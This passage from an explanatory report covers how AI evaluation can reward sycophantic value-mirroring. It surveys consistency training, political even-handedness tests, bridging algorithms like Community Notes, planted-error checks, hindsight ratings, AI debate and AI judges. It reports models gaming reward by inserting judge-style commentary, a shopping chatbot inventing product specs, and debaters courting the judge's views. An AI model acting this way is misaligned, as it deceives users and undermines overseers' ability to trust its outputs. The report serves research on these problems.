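| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
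| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Matching answers helped every model, and accuracy on the plain questions changed by less than two points. The gain was small for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already the least sycophantic, and DPO made that model considerably worse. The source of the answers also mattered. When the researchers trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 instead of its own, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%.

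The method doesn't require labels for correct answers, so a developer could apply it to value questions. But it assumes that the model answers well without the cue. If approval training has already taught the model to use the raters' moral language even without the cue, consistency training will teach it to answer everyone that way. Irpan and colleagues also warn that a model might learn to ignore too much, and it shouldn't ignore details like the vegan's diet.

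### Reversing the values

A value-swapped test measures adaptation by giving a model the same task twice, with the evaluator's apparent values reversed. For example, a tester could ask for a review of the bus memo on behalf of somebody who volunteers at a food bank, and then on behalf of somebody who campaigns for lower taxes. The tester would compare three things:

- **The verdict:** whether the model recommends the scheme to one person and not the other.
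- **The evidence:** which relevant facts appear in only one review.
- **The disclosed flaws:** whether both reviews point out that the yearly cost is ten times too low.

The tester can ignore differences in tone or emphasis. The tester should also run each version several times, because a model's answers vary even when the prompt stays the same.

The closest published tests concern politics. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, each pair containing two requests from opposite political perspectives. A pair might ask for persuasive essays on opposite sides of a dispute. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the tested model helped equally with both requests, including whether its answers had similar depth and strength of evidence. It also checked for refusals and acknowledgement of opposing views.

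Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The models ran with different settings and system prompts, so small differences mean little. Other AI graders agreed with Sonnet 4.5's grades on 92 to 94% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. But graders can agree and still miss things. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

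OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for political bias, including "user escalation", where the answer mirrors and amplifies the user's stance. By OpenAI's standard, a model may match the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay neutral. OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than its earlier ones. Charged liberal questions affected the models most.

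OpenAI's attention to escalation addresses a weakness in Anthropic's main score, which is that a model could count as even-handed by flattering both sides equally. Equal treatment can also be wrong when the evidence favours one side, because an accurate model shouldn't then provide equally strong evidence for both.

In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to catch this by scoring both the rhetoric and the helpfulness of models' answers. They asked models to argue for and against each of 50 pairs of subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. One AI judge compared the rhetoric in the two answers, looking for techniques such as selective caveats, and another rated how helpful each answer was. A model that hedges everything does well on rhetoric but badly on helpfulness, while one that adopts whatever position the user requests does the reverse.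 In one example, a leading model wrote a ten-point list against Christianity but refused to write a blanket attack on Islam, though it offered some narrower criticisms.

When Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's even-handedness test on GPT-5.5, it scored 90%, but on their own test it scored only 38.0% for consistent rhetoric and 76.3% for helpfulness. The scales aren't directly comparable, but a good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Adding Anthropic's even-handedness instructions to Claude's prompt made its rhetoric more consistent but its answers less helpful, by about the same amount.

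Phan and colleagues then used similar judgements as a training reward. Training on about 1,000 prompts raised Qwen3-14B's score for consistent rhetoric from 20.9% to 61.5%, its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%, and its score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%. A different AI model did the final grading, so the trained model hadn't just learned to please one judge. But the training reward defined balance as the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, both written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. If those two answers were lopsided, the trained model would be too. The tests also cover mainly US politics and single questions, so they could miss a model that gradually adopts a user's politics over a long conversation.

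People may disagree with the AI judges about what counts as balance. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, participants rarely disliked balanced answers, but they criticised these answers more often than ordinary ones for treating unequal positions as equal. They also praised one-sided answers more often for framing arguments in terms of fairness and individual rights.

### What a swap can't detect

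Reversing the asker's values can reveal that a model adapts to the asker, but not that it has the same slant with everyone. Suppose nearly all of a model's raters liked the language of care, and the model now uses it with everyone. The food-bank volunteer and the tax campaigner get the same warm review, so the model passes the test. This is plausible because Reinero and colleagues found that care was the top value of most liberals and most conservatives.

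Political tests that swap the subject, such as Phan and colleagues', can detect a fixed slant towards the left or right, but not one that favours neither side, such as a preference for moral seriousness over arithmetic. They also cover only the cues the tester thinks to reverse. Williams and colleagues' model treated a small group of vulnerable users differently, and a test that reversed only the users' politics would probably have missed the difference.

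The published tests also don't plant errors for the model to find. If a model overlooks the missing zero in the bus memo for both the volunteer and the campaigner, neither review reports any flaws, and a score based only on differences between the reviews would be perfect. A tester who knows the correct total can detect this failure by counting how often each review reports the mistake.

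## Do mixed panels and agreement across groups protect an evaluation?

Mixed panels and agreement across groups protect an evaluation against appeals to values that divide the raters, but not against appeals to values that all the raters share. Mixing the panel helps only partly, because averaging the ratings still favours the values most common on the panel. Bridging, which scores an answer by the approval it gets from people who usually disagree, can remove most of the advantage of appealing to one side.

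### Why a mixed panel isn't enough

The panel in the earlier example was already mixed, with 30% of its raters holding values C. Answers in the style of values P still won 62% of comparisons, which was enough for training to make almost all answers P-styled. A panel split evenly between P and C would remove that advantage, but to set one up, the developer would need to know that these were the values to balance.

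Changing the panel of raters changes the model. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) used PRISM, a collection of ratings from about 1,500 people in 75 countries. They drew 145 of the raters by lot so that the group matched the US population on seven characteristics, including religion, education and age. They then trained Llama models on that panel's ratings alone and judged the models against 75 principles from a separate, representative US panel. These models ranked above models trained on everyone's ratings. But the quotas did not cover politics, and the training still averaged the panel's preferences. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that diverse feedback can still produce a model with one set of values if training collapses that feedback into a single target.

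Even a well-mixed panel can choose only among the answers it is shown. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models and found that their English answers covered the value preferences of only 41% of people. They got better data for teaching a range of values by asking one model for deliberately diverse answers, as they did for Community Alignment, than by drawing answers from all 21 models in the usual way.

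### How bridging separates values from quality

The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other users rate whether the notes are helpful. At first, the platform published a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful, so a large enough camp could get its own notes published. In February 2022 it switched to an algorithm that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe. The algorithm predicts each rating as

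predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall mean, which reflects how generous raters are in general.
- i_u is the rater intercept, which is higher for more lenient raters.
- i_n is the item intercept, which measures how helpful raters find the note after allowing for their leniency and viewpoints.
- f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note, as positions on a line with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

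The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints only from their past ratings. It finds the values that best fit those ratings, which places people who rate the same notes alike close together. Large intercepts carry a penalty five times as heavy as large viewpoint values, so the algorithm attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before raising the note's intercept. That intercept is the note's score, and it must be at least 0.40 for the note to be published.

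In the example, suppose that 80% of raters with values P and 20% of raters with values C approve of a P-styled answer. Suppose also that the two groups are equally lenient and lie at equal distances on either side of zero. The answer then has a common part of 50% and a viewpoint part of plus or minus 30 percentage points. The overall mean is the same for every answer, so ranking answers by their common part gives the same order as ranking them by item intercept. The table adds a real improvement that raises approval by ten percentage points in both groups.

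| Answer | Approval, values P | Approval, values C | Average on the 70/30 panel | Common part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-styled | 80% | 20% | 62% | 50% |
| C-styled | 20% | 80% | 38% | 50% |
| Plain | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plain and improved | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| P-styled and improved | 90% | 30% | 72% | 60% |

The average ranks the P-styled answer above the plain, improved one. Bridging ranks the improved answer first and gives all three styles the same score when their quality is equal. If a developer used the common part as the reward, training would favour improvements but leave the mix of styles unchanged.

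The real algorithm only approximates this split, because its penalties pull scores towards zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that each note in effect starts with about nine ratings of zero. To reach the threshold, a note with nine real ratings would need them to exceed the rest of the prediction by about 0.80 on average, while a note with 90 would need only 0.44.

### Does bridging choose better notes?

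Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared bridging with the old 84% rule in a survey of 7,387 users. Compared with people who saw no note, people were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post if they saw a note chosen by bridging, and 22% less likely if they saw one chosen by the old rule. Republicans also found notes chosen by bridging about 10 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats found them about 3 points more helpful.

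The researchers had used this survey to pick the best of several algorithms, so the 41% probably overstates the chosen algorithm's effect. Their next survey found a reduction of 26%, though it also included notes with somewhat lower scores. Both surveys measured what readers believed as well as what they liked, so they are better evidence of quality than approval alone.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), an independent comparison of 8,805 notes from before and after the switch, is less conclusive. Contributors' ratings became less divided into two camps, even among people who were active in both periods. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period and gave the later ones a higher average score, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference was not statistically significant.

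Bridging also leaves most notes unpublished. According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post. Much of the delay comes from a shortage of ratings. Of 529,847 unpublished notes that met every requirement except the score, about a third would have qualified if they had received more ratings like the ones they already had. A developer evaluating AI answers can pay for extra ratings.

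### Averaging and bridging with AI answers

The closest test on AI answers is *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, in which 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 divisive issues. They rated the models' ordinary answers, as well as one-sided answers and balanced answers (with a paragraph for each side) that the researchers had GPT-5.4 write. The table gives each side's average approval of GPT-5.4's answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, and the overall average for two hypothetical panels.

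| Answer | Liberal side | Conservative side | Panel 50% liberal | Panel 90% liberal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Balanced | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

On the panel that is 90% liberal, averaging the panel's ratings ranks the liberal answer first and the balanced one last. Scoring each answer by the ratings of whichever side approves of it less ranks the balanced answer first, whatever the panel's makeup.

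These figures also suggest that a moderately mixed panel can do better than the 70/30 example implies. The liberal answer overtakes the balanced one only when liberals make up more than about 78% of the panel, because it loses far more approval among conservatives than it gains among liberals. This fits the persuasion experiments, where a clash with people's values often mattered more than a match. Training on pairwise choices could lose this advantage of mixed panels, since each choice shows only which answer a rater preferred, not how strongly.

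### Building group differences into training

Some methods replace the average rater with a jury. *Jury Learning* (2022) lets a developer choose the makeup of a jury, predicts how its members would judge a comment, and combines their verdicts. Changing the jury mainly affected verdicts on the most divisive comments. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) gives each rater a personal reward model and has a jury of these models vote on candidate answers. Freedman argues that a diverse jury may be harder to exploit, because an answer that takes advantage of one model's flaws could lose the others' votes. Her demonstration used simulated raters and did not test that claim.

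A jury that decides by majority vote isn't a form of bridging, because the vote exaggerates the larger group's lead. If the jury has the same 70/30 split and each juror's reward model favours that juror's own style, a P-styled answer would beat an equally good C-styled one every time.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) instead trains a model to do as well as possible for the group whose preferences it fits worst. In the example, favouring either group's style would fit the other group worse, so the best compromise is to favour neither, as with bridging. But the developer needs to know which group each rating came from, and helping the worst-served group can lower average performance.

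*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using bridging as the reward. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a note and calculate the item intercept from those predictions. The writing model would then learn to raise that intercept. X has since built an AI note writer that learns partly from the community's feedback. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86% growth in the number of notes shown.

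Evidence is mixed on how well AI-written notes win approval across camps. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.07% of AI notes were published, compared with 18.02% of human notes, although the AI notes arrived later and had less time to collect ratings. However, a study by R Street, a US think tank, found that AI wrote 7.4% of all notes but 13.9% of those shown. Neither study isolates the effect of training on a bridging reward, so we don't know whether such training would reduce value mirroring.

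### Values that every group shares

Bridging can't distinguish a shared value from a real improvement, because both raise approval in every group. Suppose 70% of raters on each side approve of the warm bus memo and 50% approve of the flat one when both give the wrong total. Correcting the total adds only two points, since few raters do the multiplication. The flat memo with the right total then has a common part of 52%, while the warm memo with the wrong total has 70%. This case is plausible because care is a top value on both political sides. A reward that no longer rises with appeals to one side may even push a model harder towards appeals that work on everyone.

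Defenders of bridging can reply that opponents have a motive to check each other's claims. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests that its standard will encourage accuracy for this reason. A campaigner for lower taxes, for example, would want to know if the bus passes cost ten times what the memo says. Community Notes offers some support. In a study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But those notes were corrections, often with sources attached. The reply is weaker when no group gains politically from exposing an error, or when the campaigner's discovery counts as only one rating among many.

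### Divisions that nobody measured

Bridging corrects only for the divisions it can detect. Suppose a developer balances a panel between Democrats and Republicans, but 80% of the raters in each party are secular. If secular raters approve of a secular-styled answer 80% of the time and religious raters 20% of the time, approval is 68% in both parties. The answer appears to bridge the political divide, so the evaluation counts its appeal to secular values as quality.

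Community Notes has a similar weakness. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, fitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that one dividing line could not represent all the disagreement. They interpret the first line as left against right and the second as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful, because their item intercepts stayed low even in the model with two lines.

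A developer can reduce this problem by asking raters where they stand on each issue instead of relying on a party label. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* did this and found that views on labour unions and the death penalty were only weakly related to the main liberal-conservative divide. A developer could also infer viewpoints from ratings, but this requires many people to rate the same answers. PRISM is unsuitable because its participants mostly rated answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment has more than 2,500 sets of answers with at least ten annotators each, but its prepared prompts leave out politics.

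Raters can also fake a viewpoint. Laprevotte cites research in which strategically placed accounts were used to manipulate the algorithm by simulating agreement across party lines. The risk is greater on an open platform than on a panel whose members the developer recruits and assigns.

### When the minority is right

An accurate answer can lose because only one group recognises its accuracy. If 90% of one group and 30% of the other approve of it, its common part is 60%, the midpoint between the groups, and a vaguer answer that 65% of each group likes will beat it. Bridging treats the gap between the groups as a difference in viewpoint, even if it is a difference in knowledge.

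The problem gets worse if raters have a reason to agree with the result. In September 2022, X began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched a note's final status, and new contributors needed a high enough score to write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note fitted their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

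Bertani and colleagues had interpreted a similar decline in polarisation earlier that year as a possible benefit of bridging. Alimohammadi and colleagues see the later decline as a sign that people were voting with the expected winner. Ratings alone can't show which interpretation is right, because fairer judgement and conformity both make raters look less partisan. Neither study was a randomised experiment, and X was changing in other ways.

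Developers can use bridging without rewarding raters for conformity. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements are consistent, after allowing for their viewpoint and leniency, even if they often disagree with the majority. Their method predicted unseen ratings better than X's did. It would keep a consistent rater from losing weight for dissenting, but the developer still wouldn't know whether that rater was right.

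### Bland answers and separate answers

Answers that have to please opposing groups may become bland. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, people praised balanced answers less often than ordinary ones for clarity and conciseness. Their approval was on average less than 10% lower for a balanced answer than for one on their own side, but it was 26% lower among conservatives on abortion. The researchers' standard offers some protection against empty answers because it calls for high approval as well as equal approval, so a refusal that both sides dislike equally would score badly.

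A model could also satisfy both groups by giving each a different answer. If it tailors each answer to the asker's values and only people who share those values rate it, P-styled answers get 80% approval from one group and C-styled answers get 80% from the other. A developer who compared only the two approval rates would find them equal. Having both groups rate the same answer, as Community Notes does, would reveal the 80/20 split.

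Sometimes the appropriate answer depends on who is asking, as with the Muslim house buyer who can't pay interest. Raters should then judge whether the answer serves that person, not whether they would want it themselves.

Some researchers tailor models to groups so that majority values don't crowd out the rest. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, fitted four small models to the survey opinions of 13 US demographic groups. The most effective training method improved the match with every group's opinions, but the gap in match between Democrats and Republicans roughly doubled, in the Democrats' favour. The training also changed how sycophantic the models were on prompts that revealed nothing about the user. These changes varied by group and often went in opposite directions on different measures, so an average sycophancy score would have hidden much of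 the effect.

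## Can evidence, outcomes or an opposing argument stand in for approval?

Evidence and outcomes can stand in for approval when an answer makes checkable claims, and an opposing argument can help an evaluator find the false ones. None of the three relies on trust in the answer's author, so they can expose an error even when the answer appeals to values every rater shares, which bridging can't do. They help much less with questions that are only about values.

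### Checking claims one at a time

A claim-level check splits an answer into statements, decides which ones evidence could settle, and scores only those. For the warm bus memo, the checker looks up the number of residents and the price of a pass, multiplies them to test the yearly total, and leaves the sentence about a child's dinner unscored. The warm and flat memos get the same score, and both fail the check on the total.

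The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built similarly sorts claims, but it sorts those in the user's message instead of those in the answer. Some of its labels are for claims that are partly valid, lack support, or describe a personal experience that nobody can verify. It matched experts' verdicts on 92.9% of 99 examples that the researchers had kept out of its instructions. If a message contains several claims, the grader bases its verdict on the one that the response handles worst. A similar rule would suit the bus memo, because averaging would give 95% to a memo with nineteen correct figures and a total ten times too low.

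The check covers only the claims in an answer, so leaving out an inconvenient fact is not penalised. Counting correct claims would also reward padding, and Hackenburg and colleagues' chatbots already persuaded people partly by making many claims. Somebody also has to label the claims, and a rater who sees free passes as a matter of justice might label "the scheme will pay for itself" as a value judgement and let it through unchecked.

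### Planting errors

A developer can test whether raters' values make them miss mistakes by planting some and counting how many the raters catch. Mahoney (1977) produced some early evidence by accident in *Publication Prejudices*. He asked 75 referees from a behaviourist psychology journal to review an invented study of whether rewards reduce children's interest in a task. Behaviourists mostly thought rewards did not. All the referees read the same methods, but the results supported behaviourism in some copies and contradicted it in others.

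Because of a typing error, the methods section described eight children divided into groups of three, while the results covered twelve. The groups of referees were small, but 10 of the 14 whose copy contradicted behaviourism (71.4%) pointed out the problem, compared with 3 of the 12 whose copy supported it (25%). Two other groups read ambiguous results with a discussion that either supported or opposed behaviourism. These referees, by contrast, noticed the error more often when the discussion supported their view (53.8%) than when it didn't (28.6%).

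In three larger experiments, *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning* (Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019) asked liberals and conservatives whether the conclusions of short political arguments followed from their premises. According to UnHerd (2019), conservatives in one experiment caught about 80% of unsound arguments with liberal conclusions but only 60% of those with conservative conclusions, and liberals showed almost exactly the reverse. The psychology society SPSP reports that the bias also appeared among 1,489 people who had first been trained in logic, so training raters may not be enough to prevent it.

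People can also overlook errors for reasons unrelated to politics. In a trial summarised in EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), 210 reviewers each read one of two versions of a medical paper that differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Science News' *Journal bias* reports that the researchers had planted five subtle errors in each version. Reviewers found more errors in the version where the treatment hadn't worked.

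Counting missed errors isn't quite enough, because a rater may miss more errors in warm memos simply by approving more warm memos of every kind. Stolp, Finn and colleagues (2026), in *Ideologically biased evaluation of evidence*, deal with this by using both true and false claims. They measure how well a person tells them apart:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

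Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A d′ of zero means the person is guessing. The researchers calculate d′ separately for claims where the correct response suits the left and claims where it suits the right, and use the difference to measure bias. In two German samples, of 446 and 1,359 people, this bias was distinct from education and political knowledge, so better-informed raters would not necessarily be less biased.

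The same method would work for the bus memos. Suppose the food-bank volunteer accepts 90% of correct flat memos and 40% of incorrect ones, which gives a d′ of 1.53. If she accepts 95% of correct warm memos and 60% of incorrect ones, her d′ is 1.39. She misses many more errors in the warm memos, but mainly because she is more lenient with them. If she still accepted only 90% of the correct warm memos, her d′ would fall to 1.03, and the warm language would have made her clearly worse at telling correct memos from incorrect ones.

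Nobody seems to have run this test with AI answers matched to raters' own values. The test would measure the problem but not fix it, and even experts miss many planted errors. In a trial described in *Keep calm and carry on*, reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* found on average about three of the nine major errors in a paper. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's scores for teaching videos caught 29% of planted two-point errors and 55% of planted four-point errors. For a developer checking the total in the bus memo, a calculator would be more reliable than a reviewer.

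### Waiting for the outcome

Raters who know how advice turned out have less need to judge it by its tone. When they rate advice immediately, the rating depends on what they expect to happen, and the advice itself has shaped that expectation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes first showing raters an outcome simulated by a world model that has no access to the conversation. A chatbot can make a customer more optimistic about a television, but it can't change how the screen performs in the simulation, so it gains nothing by exaggerating.

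In the main test, a customer with a particular requirement asked a chatbot about three products and bought one or none. The customer then learned whether the purchase met the requirement and rated the chatbot. A language model played the customers during training. Afterwards, 200 people shopped with a chatbot trained on either immediate ratings or hindsight ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

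| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so their immediate approval couldn't show which was better. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

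The shop is an easy case because the outcome is known at once and the requirement is clear. The city would learn the true cost of the bus passes within a year or so, perhaps after the model's training had ended. People could disagree for much longer about whether the scheme was worth the money. The volunteer might count the families it helped, while a campaigner for lower taxes might count what else the money could have bought, so their values would again affect their ratings, this time of the outcome.

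Early outcomes can also mislead. First Liberty's investors received their interest on time for years, so a rating after six months would have favoured Frost. People also judge the same decision more kindly when it happens to turn out well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* is a replication of a classic experiment on this outcome bias.

Simulating the outcome removes the delay but makes the result depend on the simulator. If the simulator overestimates how many people find work because of free bus passes, training will favour memos that recommend the passes. The model still couldn't raise its score by praising the passes in the volunteer's moral language, unless that language also influenced the rating she gave after seeing the simulated outcome.

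### Letting somebody argue back

In an AI debate, two models defend opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. Supporters of debate hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong about half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical of them. The judges assessed whether specific claims were true, such as one about how well homemade masks work, before and after three rounds with GPT-4o. It acted as either two debaters or a single adviser, with access to reference sources, and the judges could ask questions. The table gives the share of correct judgements.

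| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before adviser | After adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the benefit of debate as 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. Those figures are the difference in judges' final accuracy between debate and the adviser. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, and the difference was larger among mainstream judges because the adviser made them less accurate. The difference among sceptical judges was not statistically significant.

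The adviser sessions also show how much harm an AI can do by taking the evaluator's side. When the adviser defended a wrong answer that the judge had already chosen, only 18.9% of judgements ended up correct, compared with 74.7% when it argued against the judge's wrong answer. The adviser and judge agreed about facts, not values, but the volunteer who reads a memo written in her own moral language is in a similar position, with nobody to tell her what is wrong with it.

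A newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), recruited 507 people and used ten less familiar scientific and technological topics. About half of the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while talking to a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The gain from debate was statistically significant, but that group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the gain may reflect an unlucky start.

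Combining judges' votes helped more than having the judges talk. The accuracy of the combined votes, with more weight given to confident voters, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In groups that discussed the debate afterwards, the discussion did not improve accuracy further.

### Do debaters court the judge?

In that experiment, nobody told the debaters what the judges believed, so they couldn't tailor their arguments. The same research group had already tested what models do with such information in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). Four models chose which side to defend on 145 moral dilemmas and contentious questions. The researchers first recorded each model's usual answer, then described to the model a judge likely to disagree. For example, a model that put duty above retribution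 faced a judge who favoured vigilante justice.

The debating models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Yet they were more persuasive when they defended their own usual answer. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and wasn't playing the character described to the debaters, so this result doesn't show that siding with a judge's apparent views fails.

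Haiku picked the same side of a question in 78 to 86% of repeated sessions, whichever model argued for that side. The researchers take this as a sign that Haiku's prior beliefs strongly influenced its choices. One side of some questions may also have been easier to defend. In either case, the choice of debater and the way it argued affected Haiku's decisions less than supporters of debate would hope.

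Debaters assigned opposite sides can't both adopt the judge's conclusion, but both can still appeal to her values. Such appeals can help her check the facts. A critic of the warm bus memo could tell the volunteer that a decent city doesn't promise families a scheme after budgeting for a tenth of its cost, which gives her a reason to do the multiplication. If both sides use her moral language, it may stop favouring either of them. But if they spend the whole debate on what decency requires, she will learn nothing about the total cost. Nobody seems to have tested which happens when debaters know a human judge's values.

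### What makes a critic useful?

A design that takes less computation has one model critique a single answer before the judge sees it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), using programming problems and logic puzzles, with a weaker model judging a stronger one. The critic was free to agree with the answer. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

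In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the answer less often when there was a critic, and summarised the criticism as if it were testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest how a critic that shares the evaluator's blind spots could fail. A critic trained on the volunteer's ratings might rate the bus memo's moral seriousness as highly as she does and fail to check the sum she skipped.

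Developers can also train a critic alongside the model it criticises. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this with difficult maths problems and a weaker AI judge. The answering model's reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as the judge approved of more of its answers. The model had learned tricks such as adding commentary written as if by the judge. This commentary eventually appeared in almost every answer. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap.

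But the critic was also learning to win approval. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticism. A 150-word limit prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it harder to tell persuasive or sycophantic arguments from sound ones on questions that have no objective answer.

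Training with a critic took more steps to reach its best accuracy. Using human judges would take far more time. Each task in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, and at that rate the roughly 169,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF would take about 31,000 hours. A developer could reserve debates for a sample of answers, or for claims that raters dispute, and use a single critique for the rest.

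### What is left to judge when only values are at stake?

Suppose everyone agrees that the passes will cost $14.4 million and on who will use them, but disagrees about whether the city should tax other residents to pay for them. That question has no reference answer, and waiting for the outcome won't settle it. An evaluator can still check whether a memo is consistent, states the other side fairly and discloses the trade-offs.

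If a memo argues that nobody should have to choose between bus fare and food, it should explain why the scheme excludes people who earn slightly too much to qualify. It should present a case against the passes that opponents would recognise as their own, and state who would pay and what the city would have to give up. A memo can meet these standards whatever it recommends.

People do notice such faults. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, participants often disliked an answer because it left out counterarguments, didn't disclose trade-offs or used faulty logic. Some also objected when an answer treated a moral question only as a matter of costs and benefits. So removing all the moral language from the bus memo would not make it neutral, because a memo only about money would leave out part of the disagreement.

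Raters' values can also affect these checks. Participants in a study by Gampa and colleagues were better at finding bad logic in arguments for the other side, so the campaigner for lower taxes is more likely than the volunteer to spot an inconsistency in a memo that supports the passes. The campaigner might also report faults that aren't there. A developer could ask both raters to check every memo and, for each fault, point to the sentence that contains it or name the missing fact.

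Two memos could satisfy all these checks and make opposite recommendations. If the task is to judge their reasoning, they should get the same mark. The volunteer may still prefer the memo that supports the passes, and the developer can record her preference without training the model to treat that memo as better reasoned.

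## Does replacing human raters with AI judges remove the problem?

Replacing human raters with AI judges does not remove the problem. AI judges also favour some values over others, and training can teach a model to express whatever values its judge favours. An AI judge has no church, party or other community to be loyal to, but its preferences can be easier for a model to learn. It applies the same preferences to every answer, its developer often publishes the principles behind them, and it can score as many of the model's answers as the developer will pay for.

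### Where an AI judge gets its values

Some of a judge's values come from its early training, and later training may not remove them. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and Gemma favour different values even after training on the same ratings. In their experiments, the two families became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much training.

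A developer may also give the judge written instructions, such as a constitution like Anthropic's or a rubric that lists what to reward in a particular task. The judge still has to interpret these instructions, and the AI models that Gaebler and colleagues studied rewarded sycophancy even when given Anthropic's constitution.

Developers also tune judges to match human ratings. A judge that learned from the food-bank volunteer and people like her would probably repeat their preference for warm memos, and would apply it to far more memos than they could read.

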